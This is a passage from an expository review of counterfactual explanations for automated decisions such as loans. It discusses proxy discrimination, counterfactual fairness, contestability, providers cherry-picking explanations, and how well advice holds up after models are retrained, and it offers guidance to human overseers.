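Removing a protected trait from the training data can even lead a model to discriminate through other features. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) distinguish direct discrimination, where the trait itself affects the decision, from induced discrimination, where the influence of features associated with the trait changes. If loan officers used to mark down minority applicants, a model trained on their decisions without ethnicity may reproduce the pattern by giving too much weight to applicants' home district. Grabowicz and colleagues found that even leading methods for training fair models can induce discrimination in this way.

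Attributions can miss proxies too. *FairLint-DL* (2026) presents a tool that checks models for unfairness and tests it on Adult, a widely used set of census records. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet one racial group received the favourable prediction 56% as often as the other. The paper suggests that proxies are responsible, but the gap alone doesn't prove this, since the groups may also differ in ways unrelated to race. The tool also trained its own network instead of examining one in use. Even so, an overseer can't take a tiny attribution for race as evidence that a model treats racial groups alike.

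An overseer needs information about a protected trait to recognise a proxy for it. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines proxies using background knowledge, meaning rules about which combinations of features occur. In its case study, nobody in the data has both P and M without also having the protected trait G, so among people with M, P reveals G. For example, if everyone in a lender's files who has taken maternity leave and works part time is a woman, those two facts together reveal an applicant's sex even when the file omits it. The paper also proves that if the background knowledge includes no rules about the protected trait, no feature counts as a proxy. Proxies for ethnicity are therefore harder to find when a lender never records it, and an overseer may need outside figures on the ethnic makeup of each district.

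### Following the trait's effects

Kusner and colleagues proposed a causal version of the flip test in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. The program changes the trait and also everything that the trait affects. In symbols, a model is counterfactually fair if, for every possible decision y and every other value a′ of the trait,

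P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here x is the person's recorded data and a is her actual trait. Ŷ(a′) is the decision the model would have made if her trait had been a′. Both sides use what we know about the actual person, as Pearl's three steps do.

Suppose landlords in the south used to turn minority tenants away, so the causal graph has an arrow from ethnicity to district. For the applicant who scored 2.3, the program changes her ethnicity and estimates where she would have lived. If she would have had a 70% chance of living in the south, she would also have had a 70% chance of scoring 2.8 and getting the loan. Her actual chance was zero, so the model fails the test.

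The definition is strict enough that the original loan model also fails it, even though that model ignores the district. A minority applicant with an income of 38, savings of 8 and no missed payments scores 2.32, and the lender refuses her. If discrimination by employers lowers her income by 5, and people save a fifth of any extra income, she would otherwise have had an income of 43, savings of 9 and a score of 2.62.

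The lender could reasonably reply that it has to lend on the income people actually have, because a low income makes a loan harder to repay whatever caused it. Kusner and colleagues themselves describe a trade-off between accurate prediction and fairness in an unfair world. Later work lets the analyst object only to certain causal paths, such as the one through the district but not the one through income. Someone must then decide which paths are acceptable, since that can't be derived from the equations.

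The explanations also have to be right. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) avoids the need for a causal graph by matching people from different groups who have similar merits, then checking whether the model's explanations are consistent across the groups. But if an income reduced by discrimination counts as merit, the matching will hide the discrimination.

### Collecting counterfactuals

An overseer with many refusals to review can look for patterns without a causal graph. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes PreCoF (Predictive Counterfactual Fairness), which generates counterfactuals for each group and compares how often each feature changes. If the counterfactuals for one group change only the protected trait, the model is explicitly biased. PreCoF also looks for implicit bias, where an apparently neutral feature disadvantages one group.

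Suppose an overseer collects counterfactuals for 100 refused minority applicants and 100 refused majority applicants. A change of district appears in 45 of the minority set and 5 of the majority set, while missed payments appear in 30 of each. She now has good reason to ask why the lender uses district at all, but she doesn't yet have proof of discrimination, because the lender may be able to show that district predicts repayment for some other reason.

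The counts also depend on how the program measures distance. Suppose a northern applicant is 0.5 short of the threshold and has no missed payments. She could reach it with 5 more in savings, which is a distance of 1, or by living in another district. If the program counts a change of district as less than 1, it reports the district. If a change of district counts as more than 1, the program reports her savings, and the district disappears from the table even though the model is the same. An overseer should therefore repeat the count with different distances, or have the program change only the suspected feature.

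*On Explaining Unfairness* also covers burden, which is usually the average distance between a group's refused members and their counterfactuals. A higher burden for minority applicants would mean those refused typically need larger changes to get a loan than other refused applicants do. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) offers related measures for models that don't use the protected trait, and presents counterfactual reasoning as an additional tool for confirming and measuring bias.

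*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* notes that DiCE, FACE and similar programs are designed for recourse, which means advising people how to get a different decision, rather than for checking fairness. If the user holds sex and ethnicity fixed to get sensible advice, the program can never report that a person's sex determined the decision.

### Whether people notice

Even when an explanation contains evidence of discrimination, a person has to recognise it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares models that use gender, a protected feature, with models that use a proxy for it. People often noticed the bias when a model used gender directly. But explanations also led them to accept biased decisions. Telling them how the proxy was related to gender helped.

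That last result suggests a simple improvement. "You would have been approved in another district" looks harmless to someone who doesn't know the city, so the lender or its supervisory authority could add that most residents of the northern district belong to one ethnic minority.

A test with images was also discouraging. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues trained one face-recognition model on balanced artificial data and two others on data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty participants compared the models using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. They either performed close to chance or were misled by the maps. Saliency maps are not counterfactuals, and a sentence about a district is easier to read than a colour-coded map of a face. Still, the maps didn't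 reliably reveal bias that the researchers had built into the models.

### Can anyone change only a person's race?

A deeper objection is that the question behind these tests may not make sense. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) describes Nora, a Latina woman whose mortgage application an algorithm rejects. To judge whether she would have got the mortgage if she had not been Latina, we have to imagine a Nora of another race who is otherwise the same, and whether such a person could exist depends on what race is.

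Some philosophers hold that races don't exist, in which case there is nothing to change. Others hold that race is real but that history, power and social hierarchy produce it. On that view, one probably couldn't change Nora's race and leave the rest of her intact. The change is straightforward only if race is a biological attribute. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this view as scientifically outdated, and warn that building it into a model may strengthen the associations that injustice has produced.

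They add that even people who agree on what race is can disagree about which imaginary Nora is most like the real one. She might have the same income of $40,000, or the income she would have earned without discrimination, and the two versions could get different decisions. Pearl argues that people share a mental model of how the world works, which they use to decide what to hold fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from very different positions, and that a shared model doesn't settle the ethical question of which comparison to use.

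Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, arguing that experimenters can change one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. For instance, a researcher can send employers identical CVs under different names. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no universally agreed perception of race. This answer seems too hasty, since employers can react to the names without agreeing about race. But the experiment measures the effect of a name, which may also suggest a person's class or age.

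The objection does little to weaken the simple flip test. An overseer who replaces "Latina" with "white" in a data field and runs the model again learns how the model uses that field, without needing a theory of race. She would overreach only if she concluded that Nora herself would have got the mortgage as a white woman. The objection is a bigger problem for the causal version, which requires working out how Nora's income, address and savings would have differed. Kasirzadeh and Smart sometimes describe the causal version as holding everything else about the person constant, which better describes the flip test. But correcting this doesn't remove their objection, because they also ask how anyone can know which facts depend on race.

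They would still allow counterfactuals, but they want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and why they hold the rest of the person fixed. A regulator could ask the same questions of a provider that claims its model is counterfactually fair. A later paper, *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025), gives explanations the more positive role of revealing bias that the system itself produces or that reflects inequality in society. How well they do this depends on whether people receive them, what resources those people have, and the limits of the methods.

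### Grounds for contesting a decision

A person can contest a decision without proving discrimination. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count information as sufficient if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. For simplicity, they consider only fully automated decisions.

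Contesting a decision often requires varying features, such as race or age, that advice on recourse has to hold fixed. Huang and Grote examine three possible grounds for contesting a decision.

Counterfactuals support claims of discrimination better than other challenges to a decision, although they seldom prove discrimination alone. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and algorithms rejected him after personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, that counterfactual partly supports a claim of discrimination, but he must also show that his illness lowered the result and that it has little bearing on the work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him show the second, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have none.

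Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves an improper feature, even if it isn't the nearest. If an applicant would have been hired with one more year of experience, but also if he were white, he can complain about the role of race. Discrimination may also show up only when several features are changed together. Suppose a hiring model deducts 0.2 from women's scores and 0.2 from the scores of applicants who are not white. A Black woman who is 0.3 short would still be rejected as a Black man or a white woman, but not as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every combination of improper features. For n features with two values each, that takes 2ⁿ − 1 tests, or 3 for two features and 31 for five.

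A second ground is that the model, though accurate overall, is wrong about this person. Yaojun, a vegan, learns that a hospital's model puts him at high risk of chronic fatigue but wouldn't if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern the model relied on, and he knows why it doesn't apply to him.

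An explanation alone can't reveal this kind of error, a doubtful prediction made from correct data. Yaojun can challenge the prediction only because he has information the model lacks and understands enough medicine to see why it matters, which few people would. He also needs the right counterfactual, and nobody can reliably choose it without already knowing where the model goes wrong.

Counterfactuals are least useful for the third ground, errors in the data or the calculation. Suppose Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because of her debt-to-income ratio, which it has recorded or calculated incorrectly. She will discover the error if the explanation gives the ratio she needed and her true ratio already meets it. But an explanation about another feature would not reveal the error. In the loan model, an applicant whose income is 65 but is recorded as 40 would not learn of the mistake from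 the counterfactual "savings of 14". Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records, asking whether the records are correct, and running the model again if they are not.

### Letting people ask their own questions

For the other two grounds, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better personality test result, and then with a different race. This gives the provider less room to choose the explanation that suits it, but doesn't guarantee honest answers. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) argues that explanations from a remote provider can't reliably show that its decisions are free of discrimination.

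The limit exists because answers can reveal the model or other people's private information. For example, someone who knows that the loan model is a weighted sum can work out the whole rule from only three counterfactuals: savings of 14, an income of 65, and a clean record with savings of 8. A limit protects the lender, but an applicant may run out of questions before she finds the evidence she needs. She could start with the explanation she thinks most likely, or spread her questions over different kinds of features.

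Huang and Grote would help her choose by extending model cards, the short documents that describe a model's purpose and performance, to include the features that matter most on average. A card might not be enough for someone like Behm, who may not have realised that his illness had anything to do with the test, so they would also provide case workers, who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes, and can suggest what to ask.

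Huang and Grote argue from cases like these and have not tested the procedure on people. They accept that it would cost more than sending out one automatic counterfactual, that it may conflict with trade secrets, and that applicants could use what they learn to game the model. Privileged people would probably be better at gaming it, which could increase inequality. A case worker employed by the lender would also have little incentive to find its mistakes.

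## Who decides which counterfactual is shown?

Any refused applicant has many correct counterfactuals, and the lender usually decides which of them she sees. So far, a change of 10 in income has counted as one unit of distance, which made 10 more in savings the nearest change our applicant could make, at a distance of 2.0. If the lender instead counts a change of 20 in income as one unit, earning 25 more becomes the nearest change, at a distance of 1.25, and her letter would read "with an income of 65 you would have been approved". This explanation and the one about savings are both true of the same model.

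This can happen without bad faith. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine two competing lenders with different training data. One finds that a year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income and the other finds that it is equivalent to $10,000, so they may give the same person different advice. Programs also differ, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely varying answers that ten counterfactual programs returned for one person in an Australian credit dataset. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna et al. (2024) studied explanation methods in general and found that data scientists often settle such disagreements by ad hoc rules.

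### What the provider assumes

Barocas and colleagues studied counterfactuals together with the reasons for refusal that American lenders must give. Both kinds of explanation cover only a few features and depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to earn more, and she moves to a better-paid job. If the model also counts length of employment, the move resets it to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she had waited for a raise at her old job, a smaller increase might have been enough. The explanation didn't include length of employment, so she had no reason to protect it.

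Providers also assume that the spread of the training data puts all features on a common scale, although spread is a poor measure of how hard each feature is for a person to change. They also treat the decision as separate from the rest of the person's life. For example, staying in a job to build up a longer record may mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere, without the lender knowing.

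The remaining assumptions are that the model will stay the same, that going further in the direction it rewards never hurts, and that it has only two possible outcomes. The last assumption fails for real lenders, who also set interest rates. Suppose ours charges 12% to anyone who scores 2.4 and 7% to anyone who scores 3.0. Our applicant would need savings of 14 to get the loan at 12% and 20 to get it at 7%. The lender could base its explanation on the rate it thinks right for her or on the rate that earns it the most, and she couldn't tell which it had done.

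Barocas and colleagues conclude that partial explanations give providers a new kind of power, because neither the law nor the technical proposals settle these choices. A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy. They suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients. At the very least, they want providers to disclose how they generate explanations. They offer no evidence of how often lenders abuse this freedom, but the loan example shows that doing so would take little effort.

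### Requirements that conflict

A stricter definition of a good counterfactual would leave the provider less choice, but some reasonable requirements can't be met together. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) set out nine requirements, which they call axioms:

- Success: every case gets at least one explanation.
- Non-triviality: no explanation is empty.
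- Equivalence: cases with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: an explanation contains only facts that are already true of the case.
- Coreness: it contains only facts shared by every case with that decision.
- Sceptical validity: if exactly those facts change, the decision changes, whatever replaces them.
- Novelty: an explanation contains only values that the case doesn't already have.
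- Weak validity: putting the new values into this case changes the decision.
- Strong validity: every possible case with those values gets a different decision.

They prove that seven combinations are impossible, and all seven include success. A program that always has an answer can't also satisfy:

- feasibility together with either sceptical or weak validity
- novelty together with strong validity
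- non-triviality together with coreness
- non-triviality together with any two of equivalence, feasibility and novelty

Some of these conflicts are obvious. For example, an explanation can't contain only facts true of the case and also only values new to it, unless it is empty. The conflict between success, novelty and strong validity matters more to an applicant, because it means no provider can promise everyone a set of new values that would change the decision regardless of the rest of the file. "Savings of 14" doesn't guarantee this, because someone with savings of 14, an income of 30 and one missed payment scores only 2.0.

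Amgoud and Cooper show that the axioms lead to five kinds of explanation. They illustrate the five kinds with a program that chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach whenever the day is hot. It picks the mountains if the day is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

| Kind | Decision explained | Explanation | Always exists? |
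|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Beach | It never picks the beach unless the day is hot | No |
| Local necessary reason | Mountains, for a climber on a mild day | At any other temperature, it would have picked something else | No |
| Global sufficient reason | Cinema, for a reader on a freezing day | It never picks the cinema for a skier on a freezing day | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Cinema, for a reader on a freezing day | It never picks the cinema on a hot day | No |
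| Credulous sufficient reason | Cinema, for a reader on a freezing day | If she had liked skiing, it would have picked something else | Yes |

A necessary reason is a fact about the case without which the decision would have been different. A sufficient reason is a set of values that would have led to a different decision. The credulous kind is the weakest, because it holds only if everything else stays the same. For example, on a mild day the program would pick the cinema even for a skier.

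Amgoud and Cooper say that nearly all existing programs produce credulous sufficient reasons. "Savings of 14" is one such reason. They think necessary reasons would suit people better because such reasons are shorter and fewer, but they base this on earlier psychological research and didn't test it on readers. Our applicant has no necessary reason, because she would still be refused with savings of 5 instead of 4. She would have one if the lender recorded savings only as "under 14" or "14 or more".

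An overseer can use this result without knowing the axioms by asking the provider whether an explanation would still hold if something else in the file changed.

### Cherry-picking

A provider with several correct explanations to choose from can pick one that hides something. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who rejects Alice's loan application. He tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have been accepted if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so he should have given her the one about gender.

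Their definition follows from this example. A provider has models and explanation programs that can produce a set of explanations for a case, and a rule for ranking those explanations. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the one ranked first. The definition assumes that the rule is sound and that the provider fixed it before seeing the results. If Bob's rule had always been to leave out gender, his explanation wouldn't count as cherry-picked under the definition alone. Such a rule could even sound respectable, because some researchers, as Amgoud and Cooper note, call a counterfactual fair if it doesn't refer to protected features. But an overseer looking for discrimination needs to see the counterfactuals that do refer to them.

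Bob can also choose his rule after seeing the possible counterfactuals. In another example, a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job would have been accepted as a man earning €28,000, or as a woman of 31 earning €26,000 in a permanent job. The first explanation changes two features and the second changes three, so choosing the one with fewer changes would reveal the role of gender. But under a common measure of distance, the second is slightly nearer, at 1.025 against 1.044. Bob can report the second and make his choice look correct by saying that he always reports the nearest counterfactual.

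### Can an auditor detect it?

Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult census records, using a version of DiCE that searches by trial and error. It tries replacing one feature with another person's value, then two features, and so on, until the decision changes. In the tests, Bob wants to hide every explanation that involves sex, relationship or marital status.

In the most open setting, he gives the auditor his model, program, ranking rule and random seeds, the numbers that let her repeat the program's random choices exactly. When he claims to report the nearest of ten counterfactuals for each person, she reruns the program and finds that he sometimes didn't. When he claims to report the one with the fewest changes, she finds no violations among the first ten people, because many explanations tie. After checking 100 people, she finds eight for whom he passed over a better explanation.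 If 8% of all cases contained such a violation, a random sample of ten would miss every one of them 43% of the time, and a random sample of fifty would do so less than 2% of the time.

If Bob withholds the seeds, the auditor has to judge whether his results look normal. The researchers tried 50 seeds for training the model and 50 for the search, running the program twice with each, once with all features free to change and once with the sensitive ones locked. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the locked run changed fewer features on average, even though locking features should force the program to change more of the others. This happened because the program takes the first solution it finds. Distance and plausibility were no better as warning signs. A real auditor would find it even harder to judge, since she would see only one run of each pair.

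Detection is practically hopeless for someone who has only the explanations. Hinns and colleagues prove that if the model, the program and the ranking rule could be anything, nobody can rule out that a better explanation exists. One exception is when the provider claims to use a simple model. If applicants compare letters and find that some needed a higher income and others a lower one, the lender can't be using a weighted sum like our loan model.

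These experiments used one dataset, one type of model and mostly one randomised program, so a more exact search might make it harder for a provider to hide selective choices. They also test whether an auditor can detect those choices, which is harder than finding out what the model does. If Alice's auditor can run the model herself, a flip test on gender will show whether changing gender changes the decision, whatever Bob chose to report.

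### Models trained to look fair

A provider can also build the deception into the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) attacked step-by-step searches like the one by Wachter and colleagues, which can get stuck far from the best solution. Slack's team started each search from the person's own data. They trained models so that the search got stuck for everyone whose data was unaltered, but found a much nearer solution if the data was altered slightly. In their illustration, changing a man's age by half a year is enough.

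An auditor who compares the groups sees that men and women need to make similarly large changes to get a loan. The provider can then quietly make the alteration for men, so that smaller changes are enough for them. On German credit data, the alteration roughly halved the change required. The largest effect came from a model that predicted violent crime in American communities. The average distance to a low-risk rating was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, but the alteration reduced it to 1.8 for the others. The model's accuracy barely changed, from 81.2% to 80.9%.

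Slack and colleagues found three defences. Starting the search from a randomly shifted point reduced the advantage to 1.2 times, but the model's accuracy was only 75.3%. Using a smaller model also left less room for manipulation, but lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. Letting the search change fewer features barely reduced accuracy, but the overseer then has to trust whoever decides which features to leave out.

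The attack worked on neural networks and required the provider to know the auditor's search method. Slack and colleagues thought this was realistic because public bodies often publish their tests. A provider who only wants to hide a feature seems not to need such an attack. In later work by Hinns and colleagues, Bob uses an ordinary model and selects what to report. Even without manipulation, the effort needed to act on a counterfactual can differ between groups. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) calls this a critical and unsolved problem.

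### Limiting the provider's choice

Hinns and colleagues favour fixing the procedure in advance. Providers would declare the program, its settings, the ranking rule and the random seeds before producing any explanations, and regulators would agree on common rules for each sector, such as banking. An overseer without technical training can't check the code, but she can ask for a dated document that states these choices and have a specialist rerun a sample of cases to check them against it. She should read the list of locked features herself, because a provider that wanted to exclude gender would do it there.

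A successful rerun shows that the declared procedure could have produced the explanations, but the provider may still have tried other procedures and discarded them. If the audit method is also public, a dishonest provider can train a model to pass it, as in the attack by Slack and colleagues, so the specialist should also run some unannounced searches.

Another remedy is to show several different counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues considered more informative in many situations than the single nearest one. This works well for the applicant, who knows which change she could manage, but it helps an overseer less because the provider still chooses the set. A set can look varied and still leave out the missed payment, as with "savings of 14", "an income of 65" and "an income of 50 with savings of 10". To notice the omission, the overseer needs a complete list of the features the model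 uses and has to ask about those that never appear in the counterfactuals.

If the overseer queries the model herself, the provider no longer chooses which explanation she sees. She needs no mathematics for this, but she has to know which entries are worth changing. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist giving applicants this freedom, since enough answers would reveal the model. That objection is weaker when the queries come from a supervisory authority bound by secrecy.

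She also has to be sure that the answers come from the model the lender uses. She can test this by entering old applications, unchanged, and comparing the answers with the letters the applicants received. If the lender has replaced the model, she will need access to the version that made those decisions.

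## Does an explanation stay true when the person or the model changes?

An explanation describes one model and one person's data at one moment, but people act on it later. Our applicant may need two years to raise her savings from 4 to 14. By then her income may have changed, and the lender may be using another model.

Leaving aside deliberate manipulation and disagreements between organisations that share a model, an explanation can fail to hold in four ways:

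- Similar people get different explanations. One applicant reads that she should save more, while another with nearly the same file reads that she should earn more.
- The actual change differs from the planned one. With savings of 13.8 instead of 14, our applicant scores 2.38, and the lender refuses her again.
- The lender retrains the model on newer data, and the suggested change is no longer enough.
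- Two equally accurate models disagree. The lender could have chosen either, but a change that is enough for one isn't enough for the other.

### When the lender retrains the model

Suppose the lender retrains the loan model while our applicant is saving, and the weight on savings falls from 0.10 to 0.08. She comes back with savings of 14 and scores 1.6 + 1.12 − 0.6 = 2.12, so the lender refuses her again. She now needs savings of 17.5. Raising her income to 65 instead would also have failed, with a score of 2.32. Both suggestions were correct when she received them, but the lender no longer uses the model they described.

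Much smaller changes can have the same effect in deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of weights. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on each of six datasets, three about credit and three medical, and computed counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and another 100 that each left out one training record. The invalidation rate is the share of these new networks that no longer give the counterfactual the wanted decision.

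The table gives their results on the credit data for a nearest-counterfactual search, before and after they improved those results with their own method, Stable Neighbor Search.

| Credit data | Method | Invalid after another random start | Invalid with one record fewer | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Nearest | 56% | 41% | 1.33 |
| German | Stable Neighbor Search | 7% | 0% | 3.40 |
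| Taiwanese | Nearest | 78% | 30% | 1.56 |
| Taiwanese | Stable Neighbor Search | 4% | 0% | 3.50 |
| US home equity | Nearest | 43% | 30% | 0.24 |
| US home equity | Stable Neighbor Search | 0% | 0% | 1.71 |

Training a model from different random starts can produce many equally good models, which researchers call model multiplicity. A lender would have no obvious reason to prefer one of them to another. If more than half would still reject an applicant who made the suggested change, the advice depends largely on chance. Failure rates vary widely between datasets. The changes suggested by one search method failed in 94% of the new networks on seizure data, but in less than 10% on recordings of fetal heart rates.

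Suggesting a larger change can keep an explanation valid after retraining when the model is a weighted sum, like the loan model, with a single border between refusal and approval. With savings of 20, our applicant would still have scored 2.6 after the retraining. But a deep network can have several borders, and someone who moves away from one may come close to another. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even with one hidden layer. On the Taiwanese data, one search produced counterfactuals three and a half times as far away as another's, yet 72% of them failed after a new random start, compared with 24% of the nearer ones. Distance explained 17% of the variation in failures on the home equity data and no more than 6% on any other dataset.

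What matters more is how confident the network is about the counterfactual and how steeply its output changes nearby. Stable Neighbor Search starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks within a set distance for the altered data x′ that maximises

∫₀¹ σ(t × x′) dt

where σ is the network's output, between 0 and 1, for the wanted decision. As t goes from 0 to 1, the data move in a straight line from all zeros to x′. The program approximates the integral by averaging the output at ten points on this line. A high average means that the output is already high well before x′, so x′ doesn't sit on a narrow peak that a slightly different network might lack. The supporting proof covers only retraining of the network's last layer and doesn't guarantee any particular invalidation rate. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments, which didn't test larger changes such as a new network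 design.

This stability requires larger changes from the applicant. On the credit data, the stable counterfactuals were two to seven times as far from the original data as the nearest ones. Another method, which looks for plausible counterfactuals, also lowered the invalidation rates, but it required even larger changes on five of the six datasets.

Later methods, up to 2024, protect against shifts in the data, the passage of time or the choice between equally good models. Such protection usually means that the person must change more. In the loan example, if the lender wants its advice to hold for any weight on savings between 0.08 and 0.10, it must tell our applicant to raise her savings to 17.5, which takes 2.7 units of effort instead of 2.0 by the earlier measure of distance. If the weight never falls, she will have saved an extra 3.5 and waited longer for nothing. The lender could instead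 take on the risk by honouring its suggestions for, say, two years, but it would then have to make some loans that its newer model would reject.

An overseer can measure this problem without understanding the network. She can ask the lender to keep the suggestions it sends out and test them on each new model before putting that model into use. The share that fail is the lender's own invalidation rate. To find out how much of that rate depends on chance, she can also ask the lender to retrain the current model several times with different random starts and test the suggestions on each version.

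### When people act on the advice

The lender's own explanations may cause the weight on savings to fall. Suppose many refused applicants top up their accounts with borrowed money just before they reapply. High savings then become a weaker sign that someone will repay, and a model retrained on these applicants' loans will give savings less weight.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted once they had followed the advice. This must hold however much of the new data comes from people who acted on the advice.

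In their main example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job, and the model again rewards both degrees and GitHub activity. If many rejected applicants use tools that generate GitHub activity automatically, the activity stops indicating skill. The retrained model may then ignore it, though it will probably still reward a degree.

König and colleagues use an invented population to show that even a degree can stop helping applicants. Half the people have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. Among the others, GitHub activity shows exactly who is qualified. The company therefore rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom are unqualified. If they all get degrees, only about 18% become qualified, because they are less able to work independently, which the data doesn't record. Once they make up a fifth of the training data,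 only 43% of people with degrees are qualified. A company that requires at least a 50% probability of being qualified will then reject everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

The researchers prove that this can't happen under certain conditions. The advice must recommend changing only causes of the outcome, not signs of it. Either the unrecorded factors must vary at random between applications, as the weather does, or the causal equations must have a suitable form, such as straight-line effects with the unrecorded factors added on. No unrecorded factor may affect more than one of the quantities.

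Tests of the methods covered five artificial settings and college admissions data. In the admissions test, retraining the model cut acceptance rates by nearly 80% for people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals, and by about as much for those who had followed the causal recourse method of Karimi and his co-authors. Retraining didn't change acceptance rates in any setting for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse, which recommends changing only causes of the outcome.

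These tests show how bad the effect can be, not how common it is. The researchers deliberately made it easier to change signs than causes, and assumed they knew the causal graph. Two of them had also helped develop the method that did best. Still, they reasonably conclude from the results that a lender should recommend only steps that make repayment more likely.

Advice that takes a long time to follow is the most likely to become outdated, because the lender may retrain its model several times before the person finishes. Beretta argues that whether an action is feasible can depend on how long it takes, and that recourse methods which ignore time may increase inequality for disadvantaged groups. Retraining could be one cause. An applicant who can save 5 a year needs two years to raise their savings from 4 to 14, while one who can save 2 a year needs five. If the lender retrains annually,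 the target of 14 has to remain valid through five retrainings for the poorer applicant and only two for the other.

### Similar people, opposite advice

Two applicants with nearly identical files would expect nearly identical advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can guarantee this for every model and still give everyone useful advice.

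They treat an explanation as an arrow that starts at the person's data and points in a direction of change. A feature attribution is such an arrow, with one number for each feature. So is the difference between a counterfactual and the person's actual data. The arrow provides recourse if it points towards a good enough result whenever the person can reach one. It is robust if a tiny change in the data never changes it abruptly.

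One of their examples is an automatic check that accepts a profile photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Suppose the difference must be at least 5, and a user can change the brightness of the background by at most 6. If the background is 2 darker than the person, darkening it by 3 is enough, but lightening it would take 7. If it is 2 lighter, only lightening it works. Somewhere between these two photos, the advice has to change from "darker" to "lighter". The advice isn't robust if it changes suddenly, but if it changes gradually, some user will be told to change nothing, although she could fix her photo in either direction.

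The proof needs only mild assumptions. Each person gets a single arrow and can change her data by a limited amount. Her gain depends only on the model's output before and after the change, and leaving her data unchanged isn't good enough. The range of possible data must also contain a line that she can move along freely and that is longer than the largest change she can make. Under these assumptions, for any goal of this kind, there is a model whose output has no sudden jumps and for which no method is both robust and able to provide recourse.

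Some models, such as a weighted sum, avoid this conflict because the same direction helps everyone. But ordinary models can cause it, including the photo check, which only squares a difference. SmoothGrad, an attribution method designed to be robust, must therefore point some users of some models in a useless direction.

An overseer who finds opposite advice in two similar files can't conclude that the explanation program is faulty, because both pieces of advice may be right. One remedy Fokkema and colleagues suggest is to give each person several arrows. The user whose photo could be changed in either direction would then learn that either a darker or a lighter background would work. This is another reason to offer people more than one counterfactual.

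### What one explanation reveals about the model

Our applicant probably won't return with exactly the file her explanation described, so she needs to know what "savings of 14" implies about savings of 15, or about savings of 14 with a slightly lower income. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) argues that if the model could be arbitrarily complex, the explanation implies nothing about such cases.

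They start with all the models that the lender might be using, given what the reader already knows. Her own result rules out every model that would have given her a different output. The explanation then rules out every remaining model for which it would be false. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set of possible models less complex. As their measure, they use Rademacher complexity, which shows how well a set of models can match random labels:

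R = average of the highest value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

The cases x₁ to xₙ are drawn at random, and a coin toss sets each label σᵢ to +1 or −1. For each draw of cases and labels, we find the model f in the set that best matches the labels, and we average how well it matches over many draws. A set of models has high complexity if it contains a good match for almost any pattern of labels.

Suppose the reader knows only that the model's output has no sudden jumps, and she learns that savings of 14 would have been enough. For any set of random cases and labels, some model without jumps can match them all and also approve her at 14. The counterfactual therefore isn't informative, because the models that fit it can match random labels as well as before. The same is true if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP values aren't informative about such trees either, although calculating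 them uses much more of the data.

Counterfactuals become informative if the reader also knows that the model is simple, for example that it is a decision tree with a limited number of levels. Knowing a limit on how fast the output can change also helps, provided that the explanation includes the model's score for the counterfactual. In the earlier loan example, someone could work out the entire model from three counterfactuals only because she knew it was a weighted sum. For a reader without such knowledge, no number of these counterfactuals would be informative.

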